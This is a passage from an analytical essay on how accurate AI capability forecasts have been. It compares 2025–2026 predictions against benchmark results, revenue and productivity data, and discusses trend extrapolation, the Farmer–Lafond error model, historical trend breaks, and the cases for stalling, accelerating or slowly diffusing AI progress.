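Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their forecasts in both directions. During 2025 they came to expect slower progress. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group was looking for alternatives to the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they admit that nobody knows what horizon, if any, would amount to automating a programmer's job.

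### Fast gains and slower effects

Some of the fastest gains of 2026 came on tests that did not exist when people made the forecasts above. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its interactive puzzles, while leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard version. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

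In mathematics, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Nearly all the forecasts that can be compared with this result were too low. Even Cotra had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal during 2026. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

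Forecasts of AI's role in real work have been both too low and too high. The institute's panel mostly expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of work by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7 per cent. But the time horizon was too high if read as a forecast of what AI could do in an ordinary job. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50 per cent horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours.

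*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for 80 per cent success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The multiples are large partly because company tasks are messier and have unstated requirements, which METR's tasks mostly lack. This difference supports Naam's warning about using the chart to predict job automation, but it does not show that the chart is wrong about the tasks it covers.

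Other tests of judgement had similar results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

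Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Even AI 2027 was too low, predicting $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

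Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most of the panel expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate near the bottom of its range for the past two years. Forecasters who were wrong by years about mathematics were about right on productivity, presumably because they expected companies to be slow to change how they work. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated the public's reaction. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 per cent did.

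### Judgement against trend extrapolation

The institute scored participants in the 2022 tournament against two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend, which is the comparison Muehlhauser had wanted for the old forecasts. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate but still did not beat the trend. The comparison covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, so it is better evidence about forecasting over two or three years than about AI.

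People who ignored the trend in AI benchmark scores tended to guess too low. The AI Digest's respondents, for example, made Cybench forecasts that were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that some of them gave and found that many had not extrapolated at all. They had reasoned instead that the test looked hard, or that companies would not want to publish high scores in hacking.

Extrapolation also gave forecasts that were too low when the trend got steeper. Many respondents predicted revenue by assuming that it would double or triple in a year. Even from an up-to-date starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling gives $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Cotra's forecast of the time horizon was only slightly better than the long-run trend. That trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her forecast to 24 because growth might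 have become faster.

A forecaster also has to decide which trend to extend. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning will use too much of the computing budget for companies to keep scaling it up quickly. METR's November figure of one doubling every 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold a year. In early 2025 the slower trend had about five years of data behind it and the faster one about one, but the faster trend predicted later growth better.

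## Whether AI forecasts lean too heavily on present methods

The old failures suggest a general argument against AI forecasts:

1. Past forecasters extended the methods of their day.
2. Because they did so, they missed discontinuities.
3. AI forecasters are extending the methods of their own day.
4. AI forecasts are therefore biased towards continuity.

Many past forecasters extended existing methods, though some predicted things, such as human hibernation, for which no working method existed. Extending existing methods explains why forecasters missed stalls in progress, but not why they missed the web or recombinant DNA. In Mullins's audit, people who extrapolated did better than people who relied on judgement, which suggests that extrapolation was not the main fault, though this result rests on very few documents.

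Whether AI forecasters are repeating the mistake depends on what exactly they extend.

### Extending a measure or a method

A forecaster who extends a method assumes that engineers will keep using and improving the present technique. Extending a measure instead, such as the cost of a calculation, doesn't require any assumption about the technique. The first electronic computers used valves. Manufacturers switched to transistors in the late 1950s and to integrated circuits in the 1960s, and computing kept getting cheaper throughout. A forecaster in 1950 could have correctly predicted that calculation would keep getting cheaper, which is still true, but would have been wrong within about ten years to predict ever better valves.

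Buyers wanted cheap calculation and didn't care how a machine produced it, so anyone with a better method stood to make money. This is probably why the trend in computing outlasted the methods behind it. Computers kept improving, but not at a constant rate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for spans of about fifty years or less.

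A new method can also break the trend in a measure such as speed. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop across the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. As Grace explains, aeroplanes had been improving since 1903 but could not affect the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, so their speed gains entered the record all at once. Extending the trend in liners' speeds would not have predicted this jump. A forecaster would also have had to track how far aeroplanes could fly.

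AI has one famous case of a successful forecast made by extending a trend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon and Newell had no such series of ratings in 1957. But chess programs relied on the same basic search throughout those decades, so the example doesn't show that a trend in AI can continue when the method changes.

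METR's time horizon provides better evidence on that point. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". It is measured in human working time, so any kind of AI system could continue the trend. The trend has already continued through one change of method, when developers began training models to reason, but it became steeper. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-off jump at the start and a slope two to three times as steep. A forecaster who extended the trend in early 2024 would have correctly expected further progress but underestimated its speed.

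The measure partly depends on the method, however. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers, and most of METR's tasks have been like this. Epoch AI found no acceleration on its fourth measure, which gives models five attempts at a machine-learning problem and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not trained models for such conditions, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the change. METR's November 2026 update included more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who extends the time horizon to all kinds of work is therefore assuming either that present training will carry over to tasks without checkable answers or that developers will find another method that works on them.

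Cotra's 2020 estimate depends more directly on a method. It projects the price of computing, which is a measure, but it also assumes that training at a large enough scale will produce transformative AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues object that this link is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Polls and prediction sites are harder to classify because participants rarely explain their reasoning. The Metaculus community's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, so its members respond to recent progress, as nuclear forecasters responded to the latest reactor orders.

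AI forecasters mostly assume that measured trends will continue, not that present methods will last. The risk depends on how often such trends break.

### A model of forecast errors

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far one can trust an extrapolated cost. They take the logarithm of the cost, *y*, and assume that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

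Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and *n*ₜ is the shock, whose typical size is *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The effect of a bad year is permanent, and the next forecast starts from the current cost, whereas with an ordinary trend line the cost should return to the line.

To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the average change over the last *m* years, multiplies it by τ and adds it to the current value of *y*. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the past average is only an estimate of the true drift. The expected squared error is

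*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ term comes from the shocks and the τ²/*m* term from misjudging the drift. (If *K* is also estimated from the same *m* years, the result has to be multiplied by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).) With ten years of past changes, the part in brackets is 1.1 for a forecast one year ahead and 20 for a forecast ten years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of this, so it is about four times as large at ten years as at one. Beyond ten years, the misjudged drift adds more to the error than the shocks do.

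In 2013, for example, a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years the drift had been about −0.10, or roughly a 10 per cent fall each year, and *K* was 0.15. The central forecast for 2030, 17 years ahead, is 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. For the typical error, the part in brackets is 17 + 17²/33, or about 25.8. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by *K* gives a typical error of 0.76 in the logarithm of the cost.

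Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction, and correcting for this raises the typical error to about 1.03. Two such errors either side of the central forecast give a 95 per cent range for the 2030 price of about 2 cents to $1.20 a watt. The chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 was about 5 per cent. So far the price has fallen faster than the central forecast, which was about 27 cents a watt for 2024. Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt by the end of that year.

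To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast up to twenty years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. The errors grew with how far ahead the forecasts looked, about as the model predicts. The overall size of the errors is weaker evidence for the model, because Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the correlation between shocks to match that size. Several records contain clear breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make the forecasts useless. In the forecasts that looked furthest ahead, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

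Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies probably makes trends look more reliable than they are. They used the whole record to decide which costs had clearly fallen, so they could have dropped a technology whose cost fell at first and then rose. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, which a forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to exclude. But Farmer and Lafond note that experts also misjudged nuclear power. Expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, during which actual costs mostly rose.

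Using another kind of curve would not have helped much. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which costs fall as the total number of units ever made rises. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found it only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and the two laws' errors were usually similar in size and direction. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) attributes this similarity to production tending to grow exponentially while costs fell exponentially, which makes the two laws equivalent. It uses Moore's law for its solar forecast because Wright's law would also need a forecast of production.

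This model suggests that AI trends are poorly suited to long extrapolation. The trend METR published in March 2025 covered six years, so in any forecast more than six years ahead, error in the estimated drift would outweigh the random shocks. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs that fell faster were less predictable. METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, a faster rate of change than the fall in cost of any of their 53 technologies. Nobody has tested the formula on a measure like this one, so it shows only that the range around a ten-year AI forecast should be very wide.

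### How often trends have jumped

AI Impacts looked directly for breaks in past trends. Grace reports that 32 per cent of its 38 trends had at least one clear jump worth more than a hundred years of earlier progress. Because of how the researchers chose the trends, this figure is at best an upper limit for trends in general.

Large jumps occurred on average once per thousand years of a trend's history, which would make the chance of one in the next twenty years about 2 per cent. Yet they accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend, so a forecaster who ignored them would have been right in nearly every year but missed a substantial part of the total.

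These figures are less reassuring for AI than they seem, because AI could change the world without ever producing a jump large enough to count. Even a "moderate" jump must equal ten years of progress at the old rate. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, an increase of roughly 145,000 times. The horizon in March 2025 was 50 minutes, so a single new model would have needed a horizon of about sixty working years to qualify.

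Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant. Grace saw a fairly sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the intensity of the brightest artificial light had been growing by about half a per cent a year. Growth sped up sharply around the 1940s and averaged 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. Grace calls the link between jumps and new rates a quick observation that needs checking, but Epoch AI's description of reasoning models fits it well. If the link holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, not a return to the old rate.

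### Which way would a bias point?

If AI forecasters do put too much trust in continuity, their forecasts could still be wrong in either direction. Their dates will turn out too early if progress stalls, as Kahn and Wiener's did for transport, and too late if it speeds up, as most recent forecasts of AI's mathematical ability did. The bias alone is therefore no reason to expect AI sooner or later than forecast. That depends on whether a stall or a speedup is more likely, and people who have studied the trend disagree about this.

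### The case for a stall

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data are as consistent with a plateau as with exponential growth. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, is 6 June 2025.

They also offer an explanation, in which a model's ability is the product of the base model's ability and the improvement that reasoning adds, each with its own S-shaped curve. One can still be climbing steeply while the other levels off, so the product may look exponential for years, levelling off only once both have. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. After that, exponential growth could continue only with new breakthroughs.

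The single curve has already proved too low. A curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its inflection point, which here falls in mid-2025. The best models then had horizons of around two hours, so the maximum would be around four. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was 12 hours, and even the low end of its uncertainty range was 5.3. This may be partly because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to horizons in minutes rather than to their logarithms, which gives the few newest models far more influence than all the early ones. They had warned that they were not attempting a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

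The explanation for the trend in AI progress is more persuasive than the extrapolation of it. If base models were levelling off in 2024, the trend continued only because developers had found another method. Extending it for ten years assumes that they will do so again, perhaps several times. Similar assumptions held for decades in computing but failed for the speed of aircraft.

The AI scientist Yann LeCun criticizes the present method more radically. Sarma and colleagues report that he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. But in 2024 LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. If a different method could arrive that soon, language models might stall without delaying human-level AI much.

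Progress could also stall for lack of money, as it did in spaceflight. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Chips have improved much more slowly, so companies have had to keep spending more. But AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than forecasters expected, which gives investors a reason to continue. The risk of a funding shortfall is still a reason to track budgets as closely as test scores.

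### The case for self-accelerating research

Other forecasters expect progress to speed up because AI systems are starting to do AI research. In early November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of that size by November.

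Daniel Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now think that an AI system able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. The new forecast does not depend entirely on progress speeding up further. One of their simplest methods extends the recent, faster rate and also gives a date before the end of 2027, though that rate has held for only a short time.

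Naam replies with figures from real research showing that, between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete inside the company grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would imply. This is good evidence that AI systems will not soon be able to run long projects alone. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up in research, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time by doing thousands of short tasks. Outsiders also cannot check METR's estimate properly, and Newsroom America describes the published version as heavily redacted.

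Even if the estimate is right, a constant twofold speedup would only make the trend steeper. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. If AI makes researchers 1.7 times as fast but the next advance takes 1.7 times as much work, that advance will take just as long as the last one. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about Tom Davidson's model of this feedback, whose results depend mainly on the assumed rate at which AI can take over research tasks. Nobody has measured that rate for long enough to settle the matter.

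### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if AI systems improve quickly, the economy will change slowly. Their main precedent, as Sarma and colleagues summarise it, is electricity. American manufacturing took two to four decades to become much more productive after factories first adopted electric power. Companies have to reorganise work, regulators have to approve new uses, and workers and voters may resist them.

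This argument also assumes continuity, though in how societies adopt technology rather than in how well the technology performs. It could therefore fail as other extrapolations do. Sarma and colleagues point out that software can reach users almost instantly, that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and that a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own introduction. A factory owner in 1900, by contrast, had to buy new motors and rearrange the building before electricity made much difference.

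So far the evidence on productivity favours Narayanan and Kapoor. Millions of people can try a chatbot without their employers changing how they work. But slow diffusion holds back AI research less, because the companies that build the systems can use them at once, so one can accept the case for slow diffusion and still expect research to accelerate. Slow diffusion also offers little protection against dangerous uses that need only a few capable users, such as finding weaknesses in computer security.

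### How a forecaster could allow for breaks

The easiest way to improve AI forecasts is to widen their range to reflect uncertainty about the rate of growth. For forecasts of METR's time horizon over several years, this uncertainty matters far more than the measurement problems people tend to worry about. After two years, doubling every 3.6 months gives a horizon more than nine times as long as doubling every seven months does. By comparison, ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent, and that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

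A forecaster who gives a single range around the trend still treats continuation as the most likely outcome and everything else as noise. To account for possible breaks in the trend, a forecaster can give each possible future its own probability. The example in the table starts from the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 and extends two years ahead. Its probabilities are invented to show how the method works.

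| What happens | Probability | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall after one more doubling | 15% | 54 hours |
| Return to doubling every 7 months | 35% | About 290 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months continues | 30% | About 2,700 hours |
| Speed-up to doubling every 2 months | 20% | About 110,000 hours |

Extending the current trend gives a forecast of 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. With these probabilities, the chance of exceeding 1,000 hours is only 50 per cent, but there is a one-in-five chance of a horizon longer than a human career. By then the measure would probably have lost its meaning, since nobody can time people on such tasks. Different forecasters would choose different numbers. For instance, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will slow again, which would justify a higher figure in the second row. Readers could see exactly where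 two forecasters disagreed and later check each one's calibration.

The forecaster can also say in advance what would change the probabilities. By November 2027, the horizon would be about 90 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 270 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, a difference large enough to notice if METR used the same kinds of task. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar triggers for governments, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects unaided or automating more than half of AI research. Watching for such signs would help with assumption drag, the habit of keeping outdated assumptions. It would not cover new kinds of technology that no existing measure tracks. For those, it may help more to watch what early users do, as Licklider did with shared computers.

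Forecasts of what AI can do should also be separate from forecasts of how widely it is used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system first has an ability, when products with that ability are widely used, and when the ability measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, but they would seem to contradict each other if each gave only a date for "the arrival of AI". A forecaster who thinks human-level AI has a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2032 could add a 20 per cent chance that it will be doing a tenth of all office work by then. If employers were slow to adopt AI, that would count against only the second forecast, while a stall in AI ability would count against the first.
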